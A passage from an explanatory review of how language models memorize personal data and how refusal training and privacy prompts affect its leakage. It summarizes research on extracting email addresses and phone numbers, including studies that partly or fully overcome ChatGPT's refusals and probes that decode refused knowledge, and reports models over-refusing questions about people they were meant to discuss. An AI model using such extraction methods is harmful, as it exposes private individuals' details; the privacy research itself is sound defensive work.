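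Researchers can therefore be right to say that models memorize rare data more, or that they memorize common data more, depending on the measure they use. Counterfactual memorization measures how much a model's knowledge depends on one document, while extraction measures whether the model can be made to output the detail. Ruth's page could have the higher counterfactual score even though Colin's number is much easier to extract. The counterfactual scores come from models trained on their data 60 times, so one copy meant 60 exposures.

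Unusual wording can make text easy to recover even if it appears only once in the training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model trained on text without duplicates memorized examples with rare words more than others. One sequence of Japanese words had the rarest vocabulary of 260,000 training examples and the third-highest memorization score. The model reproduced all of it from a single token. A likely reason is that almost nothing else in the training data followed that token, so the model had learned few other continuations.

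A phone number is unusual because its digits are common tokens in an unpredictable order. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that, at moderate levels of duplication, sufficiently large models were less likely to memorize structurally complex sequences than simpler ones. Smaller models showed the opposite pattern. Distinctive text is therefore not always easier to memorize.

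### Why memorizing one-off examples can be useful

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model often has to memorize examples it sees only once in order to be accurate. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to examples such as photographs.

Each class contains many subpopulations, such as a particular species seen from a particular angle. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. A one-off example may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, which will probably appear again, or from one so rare that it almost certainly won't. Memorizing the label helps only in the first case, but one example isn't enough to distinguish them. A learner that doesn't memorize any one-off examples will therefore make avoidable mistakes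 on the subpopulations that do appear again.

Feldman puts a lower limit on the cost:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × E[k].

A learner that gets k one-off training examples wrong, each the only example from its subpopulation, adds about τ₁k to its error, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. In Feldman's example, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and each one the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit the one-offs has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of 15%.

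In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorized images, and for 1,298 of these it depended on just one. The difference in accuracy is modest, but the single-image cases are what the theory predicts.

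The argument applies less directly to phone numbers. A memorized "bird" label helps with other photographs of the same species, whereas Ruth's number only helps a model predict other copies of that number. The theory therefore does not imply that a good language model has to know it. But it is still difficult during training to tell useful one-off text from useless one-off text. The choir's page may also contain a rare village name that helps the model predict other text, and the training algorithm treats the name and the digits alike.

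*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, claiming that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results on the need for memorization apply to typical datasets. Feldman's formula gives the accuracy a model loses by not memorizing, but it doesn't account for whether the model has room to memorize everything. The small language models that Gu and colleagues trained lacked that room and learned almost none of the rare biographies.

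### Other people's data

A person's exposure can change even when the number of copies of their own details stays the same. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text so that each address appeared once. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on ten versions of this dataset. The first contained 10% of the addresses, and each later version added another 10%. They then prompted each model with 25,000 short snippets of web text, not chosen to target anyone in particular, and searched the output for addresses from the training data.

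The model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while the model trained on half revealed 57. If each address had carried a fixed risk, doubling the number of addresses would have raised the total to about 114. (These figures come from random sampling. When the model always chose its most probable token, the total rose less steeply.)

Much of the increase affected people whose email addresses were already in the smaller datasets. Borkar and colleagues compared 45 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on additional addresses, and counted only the addresses in both training sets. In 41 pairs, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the shared ones. Adding the other 90% of addresses increased extraction of the first 10% more than sevenfold. Part of the reason may be that a model trained on more email addresses outputs more of them in response to any prompt.

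Shared fragments of names are another cause. In a separate experiment, the researchers saved the model at regular intervals during training and found 177 cases, across five runs, of addresses that could not be extracted soon after the model saw them but could be extracted later. When they repeated the relevant stretches of training without any text containing the names in those addresses, all but 10 of the addresses could no longer be extracted. Training on one John's address can apparently help make another John's address extractable. However, the test counted any training address that appeared in the output, so it can't fully distinguish memorized addresses from chance combinations of common name parts.

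Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and ran the same prompts, which produced new addresses. They repeated the process until no more appeared, after four rounds. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs, they retrained five models without removing anything, and these produced fewer new addresses. The newly exposed addresses had already been easier for the original model to predict than those that never appeared, which suggests they had been close to being extractable.

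Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) had already described this pattern in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, where removing the most vulnerable layer of data exposes the layer beneath. Borkar and colleagues extended the finding from image classifiers to language models. Deleting one person's data can therefore expose someone else, though this doesn't mean that deletion increases the total number of leaks. If Colin had his emails removed before the developer retrained the model, Ruth's number could become easier to extract even though it still appeared only once.

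### Addresses a model can work out

A model that has learned a company's naming pattern from some employees' addresses can work out a new employee's address before it appears anywhere online. Enron's addresses followed a pattern so closely that Huang and colleagues left them out of their test.

Huang and colleagues gave the largest GPT-Neo model each person's email domain (the part after the @ sign) and five examples of other people's addresses at that domain. The model produced the correct address for 37.1% of the people, while a simple rule that built addresses from names got 46.9% right. Because the rule had stored no addresses, the model's 37.1% is poor evidence of memorization.

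Guessing also hides the effect of frequency. Let g be the share of details that the model would guess correctly without having seen them, and m(f) the share that it recalls from f copies. If the two are independent, the recall rate is

R(f) = g + (1 − g) × m(f).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recalls none of the details that appear once in its training data and 90% of those that appear fifty times. Phone numbers are almost impossible to guess, so the share the model gets right (R) rises from about 0% with one copy to 90% with fifty. For addresses with a 40% chance of being guessed, R rises from 40% to 94%. A count of copies can therefore miss much of a person's exposure, because the model can guess some details it doesn't recall.

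### How much leakage is left after guessing

Luo and colleagues attribute nearly all reported leakage to guessing. They also ran their tests on 16,826 cases from outside the training data. At each level of overlap between prompt and answer, their largest model recovered details from these cases at almost the same rate as details from its training data. If it had been recalling many specific people's details, the rate should have been clearly higher for the training data.

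GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Enron corpus, reproduced 333 addresses, or 0.95%, when given the text before each one. The average overlap was 0.77 for these addresses and 0.55 for the ones it missed. The shared text was mostly the names of people and organizations.

This is strong evidence that a typical personal detail in such a dataset is hard to recover, but weaker evidence about details with many copies. Luo and colleagues did not sort their results by frequency, so a few common details could be fully recoverable even though the average is low. Such recall does happen, since Wei and colleagues' models reproduced random identifiers that could not have been produced by chance.

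A few of Luo and colleagues' own results are hard to explain as copying from the prompt. Their largest model reproduced a Belarusian email address that had no overlap with the prompt, an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-Neo, given their most effective name-based prompt and no domain, recovered 1.24% of the email addresses in its training data but only 0.19% of a comparison group of addresses outside it. Guessing at the lower rate would account for about six of the 40 training addresses it recovered.

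Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, reached a much more worrying conclusion than Luo and colleagues. They searched the Pile for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on a network), checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine cases. They then gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of these details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

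The test supplied the kind of cue that Luo and colleagues warn about, because the original text before an email address often includes the owner's name or employer. Subramani and colleagues neither limited this overlap between the text and the address nor tested comparable details from outside the training data, so the 13.6% figure combines recall with guessing.

The results for different kinds of detail suggest that some correct answers were guesses. The largest model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, or about six numbers. For phone numbers without a country code, it got the area code right in about 20% of cases and the remaining digits in 3%. An area code can often be guessed from a place mentioned nearby, but the remaining digits usually can't be guessed from the text. Six phone numbers are too few for a precise estimate, but they are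 probably better evidence of memorization than the email addresses.

Subramani and colleagues' sampling method may also have raised the rate. They sampled from every place in the Pile where their software detected a personal detail, so a phone number with fifty copies was about fifty times as likely to be sampled as a number with one copy from the same kind of source. They did not report how many copies each detail had, so their 13.6% could reflect high recall of a few common details and almost no recall of rare ones.

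## How refusal training and privacy prompts decide what to withhold

GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia have no refusal training, but a chatbot with such training can decline to give out Colin Marsh's phone number even if it has memorized it. Whether it declines depends on the conversation and on how it was trained to respond to similar text. The conversation doesn't include how often the phone number appeared in the training data, so frequency can affect the decision only indirectly. The best-documented way is through the model's recognition of a person's name.

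### From written rules to training examples

In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the model should never explain how to build a bomb or give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy. The protection also covers public figures, since the model in OpenAI's example withholds the mayor's personal number.

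Anthropic's published rules leave more to judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the company's aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It favors reasoning from principles over rigid rules, and Anthropic uses it directly in training to create synthetic examples and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* also covers personal data about people who have never registered for its services, possibly including Ruth Feld and Colin.

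A demonstration is a training example that pairs a request with a suitable reply, such as a request for a private person's phone number with a polite refusal. Training makes each token of the refusal more probable after that request, as pretraining does with ordinary text. In other demonstrations, the reply gives the information requested, such as a town hall's phone number. The model can learn when to refuse only from the text of the examples, which includes the kind of detail requested, the wording, the apparent purpose and the name. The examples don't include how often each detail appeared in the pretraining data, and their writers would rarely know.

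Preference training uses two replies to the same request, one marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. In the form that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Learning to Refuse*, the loss is

−log σ( β log [p(r|x) / p₀(r|x)] − β log [p(a|x) / p₀(a|x)] ),

where x is the request, r is a reply such as "I don't know" and a is the true answer. The model gives these replies probability p₀ before the training and p during it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. The loss falls as r becomes more probable than it was at the start and a becomes less probable.

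The formula divides each probability by its starting value, so the loss depends on proportional changes. Suppose the model initially gives Ruth's number with a probability of 0.5% and Colin's with 50%. Cutting both to a tenth lowers the loss equally but leaves 0.05% for Ruth and 5% for Colin. Training could therefore leave Colin's number a hundred times as likely to be revealed as Ruth's. This follows from the formula and isn't an experimental result, and a real model may learn a general habit of refusing that lowers both probabilities much further.

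A privacy prompt comes at the start of the model's input, and because the model is trained to follow instructions, the prompt makes refusals more likely in the rest of the conversation. The prompt can specify kinds of detail, ways of asking or particular people. An instruction to protect details that appeared only once in the training data would help little, because the model has no record of how often each detail appeared.

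### Refusing requests about particular people

Liu and colleagues wanted a model to decline questions about some people while still answering questions about everyone else. They used the language model GPT-4 to generate 20 questions about each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages, and asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer them. They kept the 466 people for whom it answered at least 80% of the questions correctly, and chose a tenth of them to protect. They then trained the model on refusals that included the protected person's name. They left half of each person's questions out of training to test whether the model had learned to protect the person or only to decline particular questions.

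In the version with the best overall score, accuracy fell by 93.7% on the protected people, but the model kept only 67.8% of its original accuracy on the people it was supposed to discuss. Training it to reply "I don't know" instead cut accuracy on the protected people by 96.2% but left only 52.0% of the original accuracy on the others. Including the name evidently helped the model learn whom to protect, but it still often refused to answer about people it was supposed to discuss.

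The test included only people the model had already learned a lot about. Their Wikipedia pages averaged about 68,600 views a month, compared with 36,800 for the people Liu and colleagues left out. The results therefore don't show whether the method would work for Ruth, whose name the model may barely recognize. She would also have to be on the developer's list.

The paper describes its method as unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the paper. But the paper's scores measure only how the model answers, so they can't show whether the data was removed or the model is refusing to reveal it. More recently, researchers have tried to teach models to withhold personal data in general, which doesn't require a list of names.

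### Preference training on hospital letters

The closest experiment to privacy refusal training is in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on the German discharge summaries, then ran DPO with a standing instruction to withhold all personal data. They took 150-token passages from the summaries, choosing ones with at least two personal details in the next 20 tokens. In each of the 5,636 training pairs, the preferred continuation masked those details and the rejected one was the original text.

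They again measured leakage by giving each model the 50 tokens before a name, but this time without the name's first letter. They used greedy decoding and also sampled 32 outputs for each prompt. The table shows the number of correct names, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model and method | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, greedy | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
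| Llama 3.2 1B, sampled | 71 (46) | 42 (33) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, greedy | 6 (5) | 4 (3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sampled | 133 (50) | 25 (8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | 8 (7) | 0 (0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sampled | 226 (58) | 14 (7) |

Greedy decoding produced too few names to say much about the two smaller models. With sampling, the protection had a clear benefit that grew with model size, although each result comes from a single training run. The protection modestly lowered the largest model's score on its medical task, from 0.739 to 0.701.

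The total can fall because the model repeats some names less often, even if it exposes almost as many people. When Szep and colleagues also supplied the first letter of each name and repeated the training with different random seeds, preference training lowered the smallest model's average total under greedy decoding from 45.6 to 31.0. The average number of different names fell only from 14.0 to 13.0.

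Results on the synthetic financial documents suggest that preference training also suppressed guesses. Under greedy decoding, the original model, which had never trained on the documents, produced 3,402 correct names, and the fine-tuned model produced 3,601. After preference training, the total fell to 2,616, well below what the original model could get from context alone. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the model withheld memorized names in particular.

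Szep and colleagues did not break down these results by frequency. They plotted extraction against the number of occurrences only for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. They also didn't separate masked replies from wrong names, so their results combine the answer rate and the recall rate. Masking the names in a continuation isn't quite a refusal, although it has the same purpose.

### A privacy prompt in a competition

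*MEL-PETs Defense for the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge Blue Team Track* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that combines a privacy prompt with further training. The competition's organizers had fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on synthetic chats full of personal details, and entrants had to stop it from revealing them. The team from Mitsubishi Electric first trained the model on copies of the chats with the details masked. They then added a prompt in which they warned the model about attempts to obtain personal data by having it continue a text, and told it never to continue one.

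The undefended model revealed 756 of 19,337 details, or 3.91%. Training on the masked chats reduced this to 2.98%, and adding the prompt reduced it to 0.06%, or 12 details. Training alone reduced leaked dates only from 375 to 374, while adding the prompt reduced them to one. The model revealed all six phone numbers without a defense, five after training, and none with both training and the prompt. The defended model did slightly better than the original on a test of general knowledge.

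The instruction probably accounts for only part of the fall from 2.98% to 0.06%. The team also added a marker that closes the user's turn, which discourages a model from continuing the user's text even without an instruction. They didn't test the prompt on the original model, so its separate effect is unknown. They note that a user might get around the instruction.

The prompt's main trigger was the form of the request. A request to continue a document about Ruth or Colin would fit its description, while a plain question about either person's number might not. There is no obvious reason this trigger would treat rare and common data differently, but the team reported no frequencies to test this. The list of details is also a loose measure of privacy, since the team's example included the phrase "local farmers" as a "location".

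### Personal data already in the conversation

Many privacy tests put someone's details in the conversation and then ask the model for them. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* used this method with the names and personal details of five people. Ordinary instruction-tuned models disclosed details in 86.3% of cases when asked directly. When the prompt included three examples of refusing such requests, the rate fell to 22.4%.

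The same test shows that unrelated training can change this behavior. Models fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning leaked in 82.7% of cases despite the examples of refusal, compared with 5.1% for models that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Privacy tests run before a developer trains a model to reason may therefore poorly predict how the finished model behaves, at least for the 1.5- to 14-billion-parameter models in the study.

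But the test doesn't show whether memorized data are safe. If Colin's number is in the conversation, the model only has to copy it, so the recall rate is close to 100% and leakage depends almost entirely on the answer rate. It doesn't matter how often, if at all, the number appeared in the training data. If the number is only in the weights, the model has to recall it from his name, and how often it appeared in training matters a great deal.

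When a phone number appears in the conversation, the model can use the digits or a label such as "home phone" to decide whether to refuse, but when the number is only in the model's weights, the conversation may contain only a name and a question.

Developers' rules may also treat supplied and memorized data differently. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec classed sensitive personal data as restricted content but let the model transform text that the user had supplied, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model following such a rule could translate a letter that contains Colin's number, then refuse to recall the number in a new conversation. Whether a model repeats supplied data isn't evidence of whether it would reveal memorized data.

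### "I don't know" and "I won't share that"

A model may decline to give Ruth's number because it has no information about her or because the number is private. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls a reply that cites a lack of information a knowledge refusal and distinguishes it from a safety refusal. Knowledge refusals depend on whether the model recognizes a name, and names that appear more often in the training data are generally easier to recognize.

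Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown names, whether the name belonged to a person, a film or a city.

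Strengthening the unknown-name component made the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the component from the weights sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base models, before any chat training. The ability to recognize names therefore develops in pretraining, where a name's frequency in the data has its effect, and chat training appears to use that ability for refusals. This is the clearest way for frequency to affect the answer rate, even though the conversation doesn't include any count.

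*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced interactions between features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features that suppress this group, so the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, and the model responds that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

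A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about that person. In one study, a model asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, named one he hadn't written. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Recognizing Karpathy's name had partly suppressed the model's default refusal, even though it could not supply a correct answer. A similar mistake could occur with a film star's private phone number that leaked only once. The model might answer because it recognizes the star's name, but get the number wrong because it appeared too rarely to recall.

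The evidence that name recognition affects refusal is good, but Lindsey and colleagues' account of how it does so is incomplete. They report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the unknown-name features alone did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the activity that occurs naturally.

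### How often models decline to discuss obscure people

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B to identify Polish athletes in one sentence. The model refused for 24% of the well-known athletes, 81% of the obscure but real ones and 64% of the invented ones, with 42 names in each group. The gap between well-known and obscure athletes is large, but the groups are too small to establish that refusal rates differ between obscure and invented ones.

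*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the model was asked each question five times. The model refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and only seven of the well-known ones.

Brzezinka then shifted the model's internal activity along the average difference between its activity for well-known athletes and for unfamiliar ones. Shifting it towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes to 100%. When it was shifted towards "familiar", the model stopped refusing questions about obscure and invented athletes and made up biographies for them. Many of its refusals had evidently been preventing it from inventing facts rather than from revealing real ones.

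Familiarity only partly explains these refusals. On a larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time for athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% for cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a cautious policy about biographies in addition to the effect of familiarity. The other three models tested for refusals never refused in 1,600 answers each, although their internal activity also distinguished real names from invented ones. A model can therefore answer even when its internal activity indicates that a name is unfamiliar.

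Popularity is also only a rough substitute for frequency. Brzezinka measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Among real people and places in the larger set, Gemma-4-12B's familiarity scores hardly rose with popularity, with a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.57 for the largest model in the Polish Bielik family, which never refused. The results are stronger evidence that refusals differ between familiar and unfamiliar names than that refusals fall steadily as the number of copies grows.

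Li and Shi (2026) found the same general pattern in a broader survey, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people, projects and other subjects, and told the models to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognize one. The models often gave this reply for groups of subjects that few of them recognized. For 258 news events, the rate of "unknown" replies fell from 12% among the tenth with the fewest page views to 1% among the tenth with the most. Some models never replied "unknown" and invented answers instead.

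Models don't necessarily recognize people whose names appear on the web. On average, only 9% of the models recognized a given contributor listed in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, even though the document is prominent. Similarly, few models may recognize a name on a choir's contact list.

Li and Shi also asked three leading models which of two subjects they knew more about. In 684 comparisons between an invented subject and a real one that the model knew, the models chose the invented one only once. But their rankings of real subjects correlated with one another at about 0.9, and had almost no correlation with how well each model had described the subjects it knew. The models may be judging how famous a subject is instead of checking what they can recall. However, the description scores are not a precise measure of knowledge, because some reference answers were harder to match than others.

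### Why the two kinds of refusal need separate scores

None of these studies tested requests for private details such as phone numbers, so they don't show how often models refuse on privacy grounds. Lindsey and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests use different features from refusals about unknown names. In their example, the model refused to write an advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia because the combination produces a toxic gas. A request for a private number might activate features similar to those for harmful requests, or others specific to personal data. It is unknown whether a familiar name would weaken such a refusal.

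Even if it doesn't, name recognition can make refusal look more protective for rare data. Let K be the share of requests that the model declines because it doesn't recognize the person, and P the share of the remaining requests that it declines on privacy grounds. The answer rate is then

A = (1 − K) × (1 − P).

Suppose K is 81% for people like Ruth and 24% for people like Colin, as it was for Gemma's obscure and well-known athletes, and P is 90% for both. The model would answer 1.9% of requests about Ruth and 7.6% of requests about Colin. A researcher who counted every refusal would report refusal rates of 98.1% and 92.4%, although the privacy training worked equally well for both.

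The extra refusals would protect Ruth only if the model had memorized her number without recognizing her name. In that case, a prompt that made her seem familiar might get the model to reveal the number. A study of frequency and refusal would need to record why the model refused each request as well as how often it refused, although the explanation a model generates may not match the actual cause.

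### What remains inside a model that refuses

Refusal can hide information that is still present in the model's internal activity. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested three open models on questions they usually refused, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They obtained the models' answers with prompts that overcame the refusals. They then gave each model a neutral sentence that mentioned only the country or occupation, recorded its internal activity, and trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the refused answer from that activity.

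The probe's predictions for countries' average IQ correlated with the models' answers at above 0.8. For occupations, correlations were around 0.7 for most questions in the largest model (9 billion parameters) and lower in the smaller ones. The neutral sentence contained no question about any of this, so the models' refusals had left the information accessible to anyone able to inspect their internal activity. People who download an open model can do this, though chatbot users can't.

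Some of the information appears to have survived chat training. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base models, which don't refuse, and applied them to the chat versions. On many questions, these probes predicted the withheld answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. For some questions, the predictions also matched which of two occupations the models ranked higher, so the withheld information may still influence other answers.

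These were the models' own opinions about groups and individuals, not verified facts, and a rough numerical opinion is much easier to decode than ten exact digits. Probes from the base models also transferred less reliably for politicians and made-up personal names than for countries. So the experiment makes it plausible that a model can refuse to give out Colin's number while still storing it in its weights, but it didn't test any memorized private details, rare or common.

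## What happens to frequent and infrequent data when refusal gives way

Once a model stops refusing, a stranger can get whatever it is able to recall or guess. Models usually recall common details more easily than rare ones, so Colin Marsh should then be more exposed than Ruth Feld. Only one published experiment, from 2023, appears to have compared frequent and infrequent personal data in a model trained to refuse. It found a large difference, but frequency may not have caused it.

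### Enron addresses in the ChatGPT of 2023

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, asked an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, for email addresses from the Enron corpus. Their frequent group contained 88 Enron employees with addresses at enron.com, and their infrequent group contained 100 people with addresses at other domains. They did not specify how many copies of an address made it frequent.

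They tried direct requests and two kinds of prompt that weaken refusal, one much more effective than the other. They counted a request as answered if the reply contained anything formatted like an email address. Most other replies said that disclosing personal information would be inappropriate or unethical. The table shows the results for one reply per request, with rates calculated from the counts.

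| Condition and group | Requests | Answered | Correct | Answer rate (A) | Recall rate (R) | Leakage (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, frequent | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 0% |
| Direct request, infrequent | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal partly overcome, frequent | 88 | 46 | 26 | 52.3% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| Refusal partly overcome, infrequent | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
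| Refusal almost fully overcome, frequent | 88 | 85 | 37 | 96.6% | 43.5% | 42.0% |
| Refusal almost fully overcome, infrequent | 100 | 97 | 0 | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |

With refusal almost fully overcome, leakage (the answer rate times the recall rate) was 0.966 × 0.435 = 0.420 for the frequent addresses and 0.970 × 0 = 0 for the infrequent ones. ChatGPT answered almost equally often about both groups, so the whole difference in leakage came from the recall rate.

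The answer rates were close in the other conditions too. The most informative comparison is the one with refusal partly overcome, where the rates were 52% and 50%. In the other two conditions, ChatGPT refused almost every request or almost none, which left little room for a difference. The similar rates are some evidence that refusal protected both groups equally, although with groups this small the true gap could still be around 15 percentage points. Few Enron employees are famous, so the names in both groups may have been equally unfamiliar to ChatGPT, which could explain why the result differs from what the experiments on name recognition might have suggested.

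On the first direct request, refusal seemed to protect both frequent and infrequent addresses perfectly. Without it, ChatGPT would have revealed roughly 42% of the frequent addresses and perhaps none of the infrequent ones. Refusal therefore prevented many more leaks of frequent addresses, even though ChatGPT refused requests for both at almost the same rate.

Repeating requests produced more correct addresses only for the frequent group. When Li and colleagues made each direct request five times, ChatGPT gave the correct address at least once for seven of the 88 people in the frequent group and for nobody in the infrequent group. When refusal was almost fully overcome, five attempts produced the correct address for 70 of the 88. If each attempt had independently had a 42% chance of success, the total would have been about 82. The shortfall suggests that ChatGPT revealed some people's addresses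 readily and others' rarely or never.

A stranger who gets several different addresses still has to decide which one is right. Li and colleagues found that choosing the most common of five answers gave the correct address for 52 of the 88, compared with 37 for a single reply. The same method gave no correct addresses in the infrequent group.

### Frequency or guessing

All 88 people in the frequent group had addresses ending in enron.com, and none of the 100 in the infrequent group did, so a model that added enron.com to every name would get the domain right for the frequent group only. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of the frequent addresses follow rules such as first name, dot, last name, and that ChatGPT may have applied those rules instead of recalling the addresses.

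Guessing could explain the whole result. The simple naming rule in Huang and colleagues' test got 46.9% of non-Enron addresses right, slightly more than the 42% that ChatGPT got right on its first attempt. If 43.5% of the frequent addresses were guessable and none of the infrequent ones were, ChatGPT could have produced the recall rates in the table without memorizing any addresses.

Phone numbers are a useful check because they are hard to guess. With refusal almost fully overcome, ChatGPT gave a number for 101 of 300 people in the Enron corpus and for 20 of 50 university staff, and none of the 121 numbers was correct. A few matched the true number for six or more digits in a row, but people in the same office often share the first six digits of a US number, which are the area code and the next three digits. These results are consistent with many of the correct email addresses being guesses,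 although the model could also associate names less strongly with phone numbers than with email addresses.

The kind of detail requested also affected the answer rate much more than frequency did. With the same prompt, ChatGPT answered 97% of requests for infrequent email addresses but only 34% of requests for Enron phone numbers. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated phone numbers as more sensitive.

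Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm which addresses were in the training data. ChatGPT reproduced one long Enron email word for word, which suggests its training data included the corpus. But this doesn't show whether any particular infrequent address was included, or how many copies remained after OpenAI removed duplicates. If an address was never in the training data, ChatGPT's failure to reveal it provides no evidence about rare data.

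Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they sent direct requests to the New Bing, Microsoft's chatbot with web search. It gave the correct address for 17 of 20 people in the frequent group and three of 20 in the infrequent group. They suspect that most of the correct answers came from search, so the gap may not come from memorization. The result also shows that a chatbot can expose a person's address even if the model has never memorized it.

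### What zero leaks can rule out

A test that finds no leaks doesn't show that leaks are impossible. Suppose that ChatGPT would reveal the addresses of a share p of all people like those in the infrequent group. The chance that a random sample of n people contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this outcome at least a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With a sample of 100 people, the true rate for the infrequent group could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, or up to 3,000 exposed people in a population of 100,000. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Li and colleagues would have needed a sample of about 3,000 people with no leaks.

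Even a rate of 3% in the infrequent group would be far below the 42% in the frequent group. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the frequent addresses were still roughly ten times as likely to be exposed, or more. The zero in the infrequent group is therefore good evidence that the groups differ, but it isn't evidence of why they differ or that the people in the infrequent group were safe.

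Asking about each of a hundred people five times still gives a sample of only a hundred people, so the upper limit on the share whose address can be obtained within five attempts is also about 3%. This limit applies only to the prompts tested. Noor and colleagues likewise warn that zero observed extraction in their own tests doesn't mean extraction is impossible, and that stronger prompts or more samples could reveal more.

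The recall rate is especially hard to measure when refusal works. When Li and colleagues directly requested infrequent addresses, ChatGPT answered only one request, incorrectly. With only one answer, the upper limit on the recall rate is 95%. The test therefore showed that leakage on a first request was low, but it showed almost nothing about what ChatGPT could have revealed if it had answered the others.

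### Leakage can rise while refusal stays the same

The ChatGPT that Li and colleagues tested is long out of date, but the problem was not limited to their prompts. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that a production model trained as a chat assistant could still output its training data word for word, including people's contact details.

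A more recent experiment dealt with the guessing problem by removing the addresses that were easiest to guess. For *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) collected names and enron.com addresses from the Enron corpus. They discarded every address that followed one of six common patterns and drew 200 from the rest. They also made up 100 employees with addresses that don't appear in the corpus, to measure how often a model would produce an address it had never seen.

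They then trained three chat models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to short factual questions. This training data contained no email addresses. Before and after the training, they asked each model for the 200 addresses and counted a success if the correct one appeared within ten replies. They call the share of successes recall, but it counts people for whom the model refused every time as failures, so it is closer to residual leakage over ten attempts than to R.

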